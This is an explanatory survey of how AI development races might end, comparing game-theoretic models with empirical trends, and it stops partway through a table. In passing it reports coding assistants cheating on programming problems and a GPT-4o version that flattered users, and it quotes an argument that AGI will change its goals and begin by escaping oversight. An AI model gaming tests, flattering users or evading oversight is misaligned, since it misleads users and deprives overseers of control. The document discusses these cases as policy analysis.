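# Structural and Empirical Arguments about How AI Development Races End

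## What an AI development race is, and two ways to predict how it ends

An AI development race is a contest in which companies or states gain by developing more capable AI before their rivals, and can go faster by taking less care. Economists, philosophers and scholars of international relations study such contests, often with small mathematical models, and many expect unrestrained competition to end badly. Others reply that nobody can predict the outcome from a model, and look instead at trends, past races and what developers do.

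A race in this sense has three ingredients. The first is a prize for whoever finishes first. For a company, the prize is commercial leadership. For a state, it may be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete domination of the world. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a race needs a finishing line such as this advantage. Countries compete over GDP, for example, but they aren't in a GDP race, because no level of GDP ends the competition. The two philosophers doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work, would bring a decisive strategic advantage.

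Developers in a race also face a trade-off between speed and care. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes a laboratory that divides its computing power among serving customers, making models stronger and making them safer. Computing power used for one of these is unavailable for the others. Testing also takes time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "alignment tax" for this slowdown.

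The last ingredient is a harm that may fall on everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists three dangers. Two of them, a rival pulling ahead and war, were already present in past arms races. The new danger is that people lose control of AI systems far more intelligent than they are, which would ruin the winner along with the losers. This shared danger separates an AI race from an ordinary commercial one, such as a race between drug companies, where a company that rushes its trials does not make its competitors suffer the side effects.

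### Who is racing

In some models the racers are companies, such as the three laboratories competing for commercial leadership in Gan's model. In others they are states, nearly always the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) justifies using only two players on the grounds that few places have the necessary computing power and talent. The meaning of "race" also varies. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, uses no single definition, and its editors cite an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China.

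It matters whether the racers are companies or states, because a government can impose one rule on all the companies under it, but states have no such authority above them. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) attributes much of the mutual suspicion between states to this lack of a higher authority.

It is also debatable whether the two states are racing at all. Rendall and colleagues observe that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States, but that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count an actor as racing only if its decisions about frontier AI are primarily meant to develop it faster than others. In 2025, they thought no race to AGI was under way. A company that hurries for another reason is not racing by their definition, though its haste may be just as dangerous.

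### One claim, argued twice

Without examining any tests, one can argue that developers will cut safety testing. Testing delays release, and the developer that releases first wins a large prize. If a hurried model causes a catastrophe, everyone bears the loss, so a self-interested developer counts only its own share of the danger that its haste adds (Gan calls this the "hazard externality"). No developer can bind its rivals. Each will therefore test less than all of them would choose if they decided together.

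This is a structural argument because it derives an outcome from stated features of the situation, such as the players, their payoffs, their information, or physical and mathematical limits. It is only as reliable as its premises, and each of them could be false. Customers might leave a careless company, a regulator might set a minimum testing period, or a developer might slow down because it fears its own share of the loss.

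An empirical argument infers an outcome from observed trends, past cases or measured behaviour. Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, makes such an argument in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He looked at system cards, the documents that companies publish about a new model, and found that by 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks to test a model. Two years earlier, companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months. Brundage doubts that faster, better procedures fully explain the change, because companies would then also be fixing more of the known faults before release. But OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and users reported that widely available coding assistants cheated on programming problems.

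That reply is somewhat persuasive, but it rests on a handful of cases rather than a count of faults before and after. Brundage's evidence is stronger for the claim that testing periods shrank than for the claim that competition caused them to shrink.

He makes both a structural argument, from the benefits of being first, and an empirical one, from what companies already do, and the two have different weaknesses. If a law made six months of testing compulsory, the old trend would be a poor guide, but the structural argument would still help predict where the law would come under pressure. If testing periods grew longer without a law, some premise of the structural argument would have to be wrong.

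A structural argument yields a conditional prediction, a claim of the form "if these conditions hold, this outcome follows". Concluding that the outcome will happen also requires observations showing that the conditions hold.

Besides incentives, structural arguments can start from physical law or from limits on information or computation. Some people argue that every competitor needs energy and materials, so those that capture the most will displace the rest, whatever anyone intends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Some people infer from this that developers could never verify that an advanced AI is safe, however much time they had in the race.

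An argument based on incentives can fail if a treaty or liability law changes those incentives. The laws of thermodynamics and mathematical theorems can't be changed, but they may not apply to the case. For example, Turing's proof rules out a single method that works for all programs, but a developer might need to check only one program, which it can design to be easier to check.

### Two small games

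Arguments from incentives use terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The decision-makers are called players, and a payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome.

A British army memorandum of 1903, quoted by Jervis, is a good first example. Britain was considering a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and Russia might build one too. Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it alone built, and would be much worse off if Russia alone built. If both built, the railways would offset each other and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memorandum recommended building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

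We now restore that possibility and assume that each government would most like to build the only railway but would rather see no railways than two. In each cell, the first number is Britain's payoff and the second is Russia's.

| | Russia does not build | Russia builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain does not build** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Britain builds** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Russia doesn't build, Britain gets 4 by building and 3 by not building. If Russia builds, Britain gets 2 by building and 0 by not building. Building is therefore Britain's dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. The same is true for Russia. Both therefore build and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if neither built. This outcome is the table's only equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

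A game with this order of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to explain the game to psychologists. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attach the same numbers (4, 3, 2 and 0) to racing and not racing towards AGI, to set out the view they then attack. They warn readers not to place much weight on anything about the numbers except their order.

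The stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau, looks similar but works differently. Two hunters can catch a stag only together. Either can leave his post to chase a hare, but both would rather have the stag.

| | Second hunter stays for the stag | Second hunter chases a hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter stays for the stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunter chases a hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither hunter has a dominant strategy, because staying is best if the other stays (4 against 3) and leaving is best if the other leaves (2 against 0). The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both stay and a worse one where both leave. A hunter's best choice depends on how much he trusts his partner to stay. If he thinks the probability of that is p, staying is worth 4p on average and leaving is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Staying is better only if p is above two thirds.

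Jervis remarks that a hunter who will starve if he catches nothing may desert even a partner he trusts a great deal. For example, if catching nothing is worth −10 instead of 0, p has to exceed 12/13, or about 92%, for cooperation to be the better choice.

This kind of trust doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because a player who is certain the other will hold back still gains by defecting. Whether trust helps therefore depends on which payoff table fits the race. Neither may fit. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of the conflicts scholars apply them to.

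### Where the race models come from

In the 1930s the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson modeled an arms race between two states with a pair of equations. If x and y are their levels of armament, x changes at the rate ay − mx + g, where a measures how strongly the first state reacts to the second, m how heavily its own arms burden it, and g its standing grievance. A matching equation for y has coefficients b, n and h. Arms levels settle if mn is greater than ab and grow without limit if it is smaller.

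The states in Richardson's model react without reasoning. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) added reasoning by treating enemies as bargainers who also share an interest in avoiding disaster. From the late 1970s, economists built models of patent races, in which firms spend on research to reach an invention first. Gan names Loury, Dasgupta and Stiglitz, and Harris and Vickers among his forerunners. Firms in these models hurry to win a prize, but they don't risk a disaster that would harm them all. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added that risk. Its teams can win by skimping on precautions, but doing so risks a disaster that leaves every team with a payoff of zero. Roussel and colleagues credit the paper with the first formal account of a race to the bottom on the way to superintelligence.

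### Five things to predict

Someone who asks how a race ends may be asking for a direction, a threshold, a date or a probability, or whether a stable outcome exists. These answers require different inputs, so an argument can be sound for one and worthless for another.

The easiest prediction to make is whether a change raises or lowers the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk of disaster rises with the teams' enmity, which is how much each team minds a rival's success. We can use that result without measuring any team's enmity. But even the direction of an effect can depend on the model's assumptions. Adding teams usually raises the risk, though it can lower it when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking.

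Finding a stable outcome requires only the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. The stag hunt, for example, keeps its two equilibria under any change of numbers that preserves the order. But Roussel and colleagues state that game theory can identify stable outcomes without predicting which strategy a rival will pick. When there are two stable outcomes, the payoffs alone don't determine what the players will do.

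Calculating a threshold requires the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. The hunters' threshold rose from two-thirds to 92% when one payoff changed. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, and look for the level of harm from losing control of AI above which a state does better to pause. They then cite expert statements and opinion polls to argue that people increasingly see this harm as high. This is evidence about whether the perceived harm is rising, but it does not show which side of the threshold any government is now on.

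Neither table above includes time, so neither can be used to predict a date. Gan's model does, and in it Gan assumes that three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a shared rule on research would extend this to 69 months. Gan took the 18-month figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says that such numbers are not estimates.

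People who forecast dates rely mostly on trends and judgement, and their forecasts can differ widely. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people, while Sarah Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away.

Estimating the probability of disaster is harder still. Gan uses a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. At a steady 1% a month, the chance over a year is about 11%. In his scenario, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 75% if the laboratories race and 4.1% if they follow the common rule. But the 75% is another of the scenario's assumptions, and the 4.1% depends on it. There is no record of losing control over superintelligent AIs from which to estimate the rate, the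 way engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate from thousands of pumps.

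## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think an AI race must end badly usually claim that every competitor will race whatever the others do. Racing would then be a dominant strategy, and the race would have the same structure as the two railways to Seistan. The full argument combines the claims of three writers, and in something close to their own terms it runs as follows:

1. The first state to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, gains economic and military predominance. A rival only months behind may never catch up.
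2. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but making AGI and "firing" it are the same action. A state that held back has nothing to retaliate with.
3. No treaty will hold, because breaking out of it is too easy and enforcing it is nearly impossible.
4. Each competitor will therefore build AGI as fast as it can, whatever the others do.
5. AGI will not stay under human control indefinitely. Even if its goals match ours at first, it will eventually change them, and it will begin by escaping oversight.
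6. The race therefore ends in human extinction.

The first premise and the worry about breakout come from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called any arms control equilibrium around superintelligence extremely unstable. The second premise and the doubt about enforcement come from a 2026 social media post by Hunter Ash. The last two steps come from *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, a forum essay by A. Nobody. The same writer's later book, *Driven to Extinction*, is slightly more cautious and calls lasting human control "overwhelmingly unlikely". Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win, and Ash, who says he is about as far from an AI safety advocate as anyone can be, don't go as far as step 6, but all three arguments depend on step 4.

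### The threshold

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, disputes that step. The post quotes Aschenbrenner and Ash, then sets up a game in which two players each choose to build superintelligence or to pause. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it wins the race. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. With probability q, the winner loses control of its AI and both players get −D. Otherwise, the winner gets W and the loser gets −W.

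When both players race and no disaster follows, each is as likely to gain W as to lose it. These gains and losses cancel out, so the average payoff when both race is −qD. The table gives all four payoffs, first as formulas and then with W = 1 and D = 9, which makes a disaster nine times as bad as victory is good.

| A player's choice and its rival's | Payoff | q = 0.05 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
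| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −qD | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Player races alone | −qD + (1 − q)W | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Player pauses alone | −qD − (1 − q)W | −1.40 | −2.60 |

If the rival races, racing is always better than pausing, by (1 − q)W. If the rival pauses, racing is better only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which means q is below W/(W + D). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when q is below that threshold. When q is above it, the game is a stag hunt, because a player who expects the other to pause does best by pausing too.

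With W = 1 and D = 9, the threshold for q is 10%. If its rival pauses, a player gets 0 by pausing too. By racing, it gains 0.50 at q = 0.05 but loses 1.00 at q = 0.2.

Ash claims that deterrence fails unless the probability of disaster is "well north of 50%". In this model, that is true only if D is smaller than W, meaning that ruin is less bad than victory is good. One reader of the post defended something like this, arguing that winning could mean shaping the whole future and that, for an individual leader, fast progress could mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The author replied that few people in government take life extension into account, though the heads of AI companies might.

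The author also uses Ash's second premise against him. Building nuclear weapons and launching them are different games. In the post's example, a bomb costs 1 to build and lets a sole owner take 2 from its rival, which gives a prisoner's dilemma. But a state that launches against a rival able to retaliate loses 2, so it prefers to hold fire as long as the other does. If the other launches, it loses 5 by holding fire and 4 by launching too, which makes the game a stag hunt. If making AGI and firing it are one action, as Ash claims, then building AGI is like launching, and the chance of losing control discourages building as the enemy's retaliation discourages launching.

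### Fear of losing and the need for trust

Ash worries most about how terrible it would be to lose, but the size of that loss doesn't affect the threshold. We find the threshold by comparing pausing together with racing alone, and the player doesn't come second in either case. If coming second were worth −9 instead of −1, as bad as the disaster itself, the threshold would still be 10%.

The loss does affect how much trust a pause requires. Suppose q = 0.2 and a player thinks its rival will pause with probability p. Pausing is worth −2.6(1 − p) on average, and racing is worth −p − 1.8(1 − p), so pausing is better if p is above 44%. If coming second is worth −9, p must be above 80%. Ash's worry therefore holds in a weaker form. Fear of losing can't turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make mutual pausing very hard to reach. The trust needed also rises as q falls towards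 the threshold. At q = 0.11, with the loss back at −1, it is about 90%.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that much less trust is enough. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival, but argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack data centres before the project is complete. An AI that could defeat any army would be ruinous if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, it would give the few people in charge the means to overthrow their own democracy.

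They call the result a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do the same. This fits their view that verification could be "far from perfect".

But another of their examples is much less encouraging. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it builds one. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. A state that cares only about survival would build. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would not build. Verification can therefore be loose only if racing is very dangerous, so their argument depends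 heavily on the three dangers.

### Going carefully instead of stopping

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries facing a different choice. Neither can pause. Each either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risk, and exactly one gets there first. The first country receives a payoff of A, and the second receives B, which is also positive because it can adopt the technology later. If both countries make the same choice, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. The countries choose once, at the same time, and agree about all these quantities.

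A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. On average it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the same two equilibria as the stag hunt. For example, suppose A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.25, so that accelerating alone gains 1.5 before subtracting c. Two countries at the baseline pace can each expect 7. A country that accelerates alone can expect 7.5 if c is 1, so it has a reason to accelerate, but only 6.5 if c is 2, so it would do better to stay at the baseline. Despite the report's title, its model yields a prisoner's dilemma only for some values of A, B, x and c.

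In this model, the fear of coming second does affect the threshold. If B falls from 4 to 0, the gain from accelerating alone rises from 1.5 to 2.5, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma even when c is 2. This is because two countries developing AGI carefully are still competing, and one of them will come second, whereas two countries that have stopped are not competing. In these models, then, when both sides trust each other, fear of losing can still break a deal to develop AGI carefully but not a deal to stop.

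Governments can also revise their choices during the race. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both players defect. Both can foresee this in the round before, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Without a known last round, patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate. But the arrival of AGI ends the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore let AGI arrive in any round with a fixed probability, and in each round without it, both countries receive a return on ordinary AI progress. In one version, both countries stay at the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently.

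With the numbers above and c = 1, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a country earns 1 in each round if both stay at the baseline, 1.2 if it accelerates alone and 0.8 if both accelerate. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country can expect 16 from keeping the agreement and 13.7 from breaking it. At 90%, it can expect 7.1 from keeping it and 7.5 from breaking it. So agreements are hardest to sustain when both sides think AGI is close, which is probably when they would matter most. Abraham and colleagues hold the probability constant and leave one that rises over time to future work. Other models address timing directly by analyzing when competitors stop.

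### When one side is ahead

The players in the games so far have been equals. Roussel and colleagues model a race in which one state leads and a state that pauses can still win later with a safer system. They sort outcomes into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race; in Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to; in Safe Harmony, both pause; and in Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

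Which world the states are in depends partly on how bad losing control would be compared with how good a safe win would be. For two equal states, a winner-take-all prize, and fairly low uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, the formulas give Preemption if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, Trust up to about 8.9 times, and Safe Harmony beyond that. If the winner's advantage shrinks by 30%, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

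Subversion requires unequal states. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both states raced or both paused, and that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then does better to pause even if the laggard races. The laggard does race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 10% to about 33%. So a leader's restraint is not enough to end a race, even when it is the leader's best choice.

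These boundaries also depend on the 15% chance of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues assign to racing. They note that median expert forecasts of human extinction are around 5%, but they wanted a figure that also covered outcomes such as a permanent loss of control. They chose 15% after citing a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of such disasters, and an earlier survey that put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. The surveys make 15% reasonable, but they would support 10% or 20% about equally well.

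The choice of figure matters because it sets both the risk of racing and the speed gained, and in the model a state gains more speed by giving up more safety. If racing carried a 5% risk instead, and so gained states less speed, the boundary between Preemption and Trust would rise from 1.6 to about 2.9. If states could gain the same speed as before at that smaller risk, the boundary would rise to about 6.8.

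### How much is winning worth?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the first premise. They start with the payoffs of the railway game (4, 3, 2 and 0) and revise them. First they argue that a race would raise the risks of AI takeover, misuse and nuclear war, so they lower the payoff for both sides racing from 2 to 1. This makes the race worse, but it is still a prisoner's dilemma. Then they argue that a winner may not gain the power to dominate everyone else, so they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3.

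A state whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether it races or holds back. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This result is weaker than it sounds, because with these numbers racing is never worse than holding back and is still better against a rival who races. They would get a stag hunt if they also lowered the lone racer's payoff to reflect the risk of losing control, as the August 2026 post does. They acknowledge that extinction may be far worse than a rival's dominance, and that their numbers may therefore make racing look better than it is.

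Their reasons for doubting that the winner would dominate are more persuasive than the table. A small lead may not be enough, since a state might need AI many steps ahead of its rival's. Large leads are also hard to keep, because rivals can train their own systems on a leading model's outputs or steal the model itself. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, and only the top level would keep out a determined and well-funded state. A state that expected to lose could also sabotage or bomb a rival's data centre.

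The usual reply is that AI may start to improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid improvement would also make it more likely that nobody stayed in control. Both points favour restraint. If W falls from 1 to 0.5 and D stays at 9, the threshold falls from 10% to about 5%. A greater chance of losing control raises q.

### More players, and different risks

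All these models have two players and a disaster that harms both. Adding players to the August 2026 game need not change the comparison between pausing together and racing alone, but each player then has to trust all its rivals. If a player has five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of pausing, the chance that all five pause is 59%. The players may also not act as single decision-makers. Roussel and colleagues point out that a president who faces an election every four years may put short-term advantage ahead of the country's long-term interest.

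The August 2026 post also assumes that the first superintelligence prevents any later one from doing harm. If a loser's AI could also cause a disaster, and the risk were high enough, pausing might be the best choice even if a rival races.

The risk also probably depends on who wins. An essay in TIME describes a common worry that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one will determine the future. Suppose a developer puts the risk at 5% if it wins and 30% if its rival does. With W = 1 and D = 9, it gets 0.50 by racing alone, so it races if the rival pauses. It also races if the rival races, because otherwise the rival is sure to win. The rival may likewise believe that it is the safer one. Both would then see a prisoner's dilemma, even if an impartial expert put the risk at 20% whoever won and saw a stag hunt.

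### What the competitors believe

Decision-makers act on their own estimates of q. Suppose that W = 1 and D = 9, and that one government puts q at 5% and another at 20%. The first races whatever the second does. The second would like both to pause, but it knows that the first won't, so it races too, because it prefers the −1.80 from racing to the −2.60 from pausing alone. One sceptical government is therefore enough to start a race. Abraham and colleagues accordingly make cooperation depend on a shared assessment of the danger. The August 2026 post argues that most of the relevant leaders already take the danger seriously enough, and cites public estimates of 10% or more by two heads of AI companies. When D is nine times W, the threshold is exactly 10%.

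This is a problem for the argument at the start of this section. If AGI is certain to escape human control, as the fifth premise implies, then q is close to 1, and a competitor who knows this has nothing to gain by racing. So the fourth and fifth premises can both be true only if the competitors don't believe the fifth. They may not believe it, but then the race results from a mistake about the danger. Better evidence could correct that mistake, so it is hard to call the outcome inevitable.

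Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Companies may be building AI as fast as they can although speed doesn't serve even their selfish interests. Similarly, Grace says, chess champions may be playing hard against one another, but if all the prizes are for checkers, they are not at a chess tournament. Grace also compares the companies to cities that haul wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that another city will get the treasure first, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. So the fact that companies are hurrying can't establish the fourth premise.

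### Can the competitors check on each other?

Someone who expects a race can concede all this and still rely on the third premise. Aschenbrenner mentions both the incentive to break out of a treaty and the fear that others will. In a stag hunt, that fear alone is enough to make a party break out. The August 2026 post agrees that verification and assurance are the hard part, and claims only that the game theory allows an agreement. Another worry is that restraint would be lopsided. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* reports the blogger Scott Alexander's objection that a campaign to slow AI would mostly slow the United States.

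Inspectors must also see enough to detect cheating without learning military secrets, a difficulty Katzke and Futerman take from research on arms control. They think a treaty limited to superintelligence could meet both requirements, because building superintelligence would need enormous data centres that other states can see from outside and that a government could keep separate from its military's computers. They admit that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better chips and algorithms to eventually make large data centres unnecessary. If they are right, inspection will get harder the longer an agreement lasts.

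Inspection alone is not enough for leaders who believe q is below the threshold. They would be tempted to cheat even if they were sure the other side was complying, so the agreement would also need penalties. At q = 0.05 in the worked example, a lone racer gains 0.50. A penalty worth more than 1 would remove the temptation if it had at least an even chance of being applied. But it would have to take effect before the cheating state finished building a superintelligence, since a state that controlled one could probably ignore the penalty. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the order of the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more hopeful about enforcement, but they say it would have to be very strong and that few concrete proposals exist.

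## Models of how much safety competitors give up

In the games above, each player either races or holds back. Armstrong and colleagues model how careful a developer chooses to be once it has decided to race.

In this model, each team has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The chance that this AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, regardless of the levels the losers chose. If the winner chose 0.7, the disaster probability q is 30%.

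In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. They leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

### How much safety a lead buys

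Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, its rival can overtake only by going just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of almost s − Δ. If the rival lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI is safe with probability s and the rival values that result at 1 − e. The rival has no reason to overtake if

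(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. More safety would let the rival overtake it, and less would add danger to a race it was already winning. The original paper gives the same formula with almost no algebra, and so does *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which writes out the payoffs.

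With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. The rival could overtake only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain and gain it nothing. If enmity is 0.4, the leader chooses 0.5. The rival could then overtake with a safety level just under 0.3, which would be worth just under 0.3 to it, but letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

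Lower enmity makes the race safer because the teams have less to gain by beating each other. Bova and colleagues use this to analyse a "windfall clause", a promise by each company to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose that enmity is 1, that each company pledges half the prize, and that it considers it 40% as bad as a disaster for the prize to be donated. The effective enmity then falls to 0.625, and a company with a lead of 0.2 raises its safety level from 0.2 to 0.32. However, the companies would have to trust the winner to pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

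When two teams are equally capable, the formula gives a safety level of 0 at any enmity above zero, so even teams that only slightly mind losing to each other are certain to cause a disaster. At any shared safety level above 0, either team can win outright by going slightly lower, much as two shops selling the same goods can keep undercutting each other. Real developers seem unlikely to go all the way to zero, and the result depends on the assumption that the higher score always wins.

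*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption and lets luck affect who wins. A parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how reliably the higher score wins. As m grows without limit, the results approach the formula above. For two equal states with an enmity of 1, the paper's payoffs imply a safety level of 2/m, capped at 1.

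| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a score 0.2 higher | Safety level of two equal states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 1 |
| 5 | 73% | 0.4 |
| 20 | 98% | 0.1 |
| No limit | 100% | 0 |

Certain disaster is therefore an extreme case, but competitors still take fewer precautions as small leads become more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect this to happen as a technology matures and developers learn which efforts will succeed. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American government could forecast how long the work would take. It spent heavily to speed up the work and later went ahead with the first test although Edward Teller feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The example fits the model, but the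 United States had entered the war by then, which could explain the haste just as well.

### Knowing a rival's strength

Armstrong and colleagues also model teams that know less. They draw each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. When µ is large, capability matters much more than skimping on safety. The next table applies their formulas to two teams.

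| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, e = 1 and µ = 2 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 and µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

In the first column, every increase in knowledge makes the race more dangerous, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only when both teams are weak. When each team knows both teams' capabilities, even two strong teams cut their precautions if they are close in capability. If µ is large, two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak.

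The second column shows an exception that the paper's abstract omits. When enmity and µ are both low, knowing the rival's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. Knowing neither is still safest, but that may be hard to maintain, since developers learn about their own capabilities by doing the work.

Another exception depends on how much luck affects who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states which learn about each other may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close together and cut their precautions drastically. When luck matters little and small leads are very decisive, the second effect can dominate, making public knowledge more dangerous than private knowledge. With more luck, public knowledge is safer. In the example they plot, the switch comes at m = 6, where a state with a score advantage of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

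The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can do harm. Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that Soviet factories were making missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case and three others to illustrate their model, so they are not an independent test of it. The missile case also uses "risk" in a different sense from the model, to mean a build-up of weapons rather than carelessness in developing them.

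All of this assumes that the competitors have no agreement to protect. Gan, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can pace themselves, and find that hidden capabilities make this restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can interfere with building trust. Keeping capabilities secret may therefore make sense in an unrestrained race but undermine an attempt to end one.

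### When developers copy success

The competitors in these models calculate their best choice, whereas those in an evolutionary model copy whoever is doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses an evolutionary model to study a race that lasts a fixed number of development rounds. Developers compete in pairs. Safe developers pay a cost in every round, while unsafe ones avoid it and work faster. Each round brings some income from AI products, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize, which the two share if they finish together.

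A disaster may wipe out everything unsafe developers have earned, and in any round they may be found out and earn nothing from that round's products. A developer can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy its rival's previous move. From time to time, developers compare results and tend to adopt the more successful strategy.

When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the income along the way, so we can ignore that income and the cost of safety. Suppose the prize is 100 and unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Han and colleagues divide a developer's winnings by the number of rounds it needs, so a prize won in two-thirds of the time counts as 150. This gives the following payoffs for a developer that is always safe or always unsafe.

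| A developer's choice and its rival's | 20% risk of disaster | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both unsafe | 60 | 30 | 7.5 |
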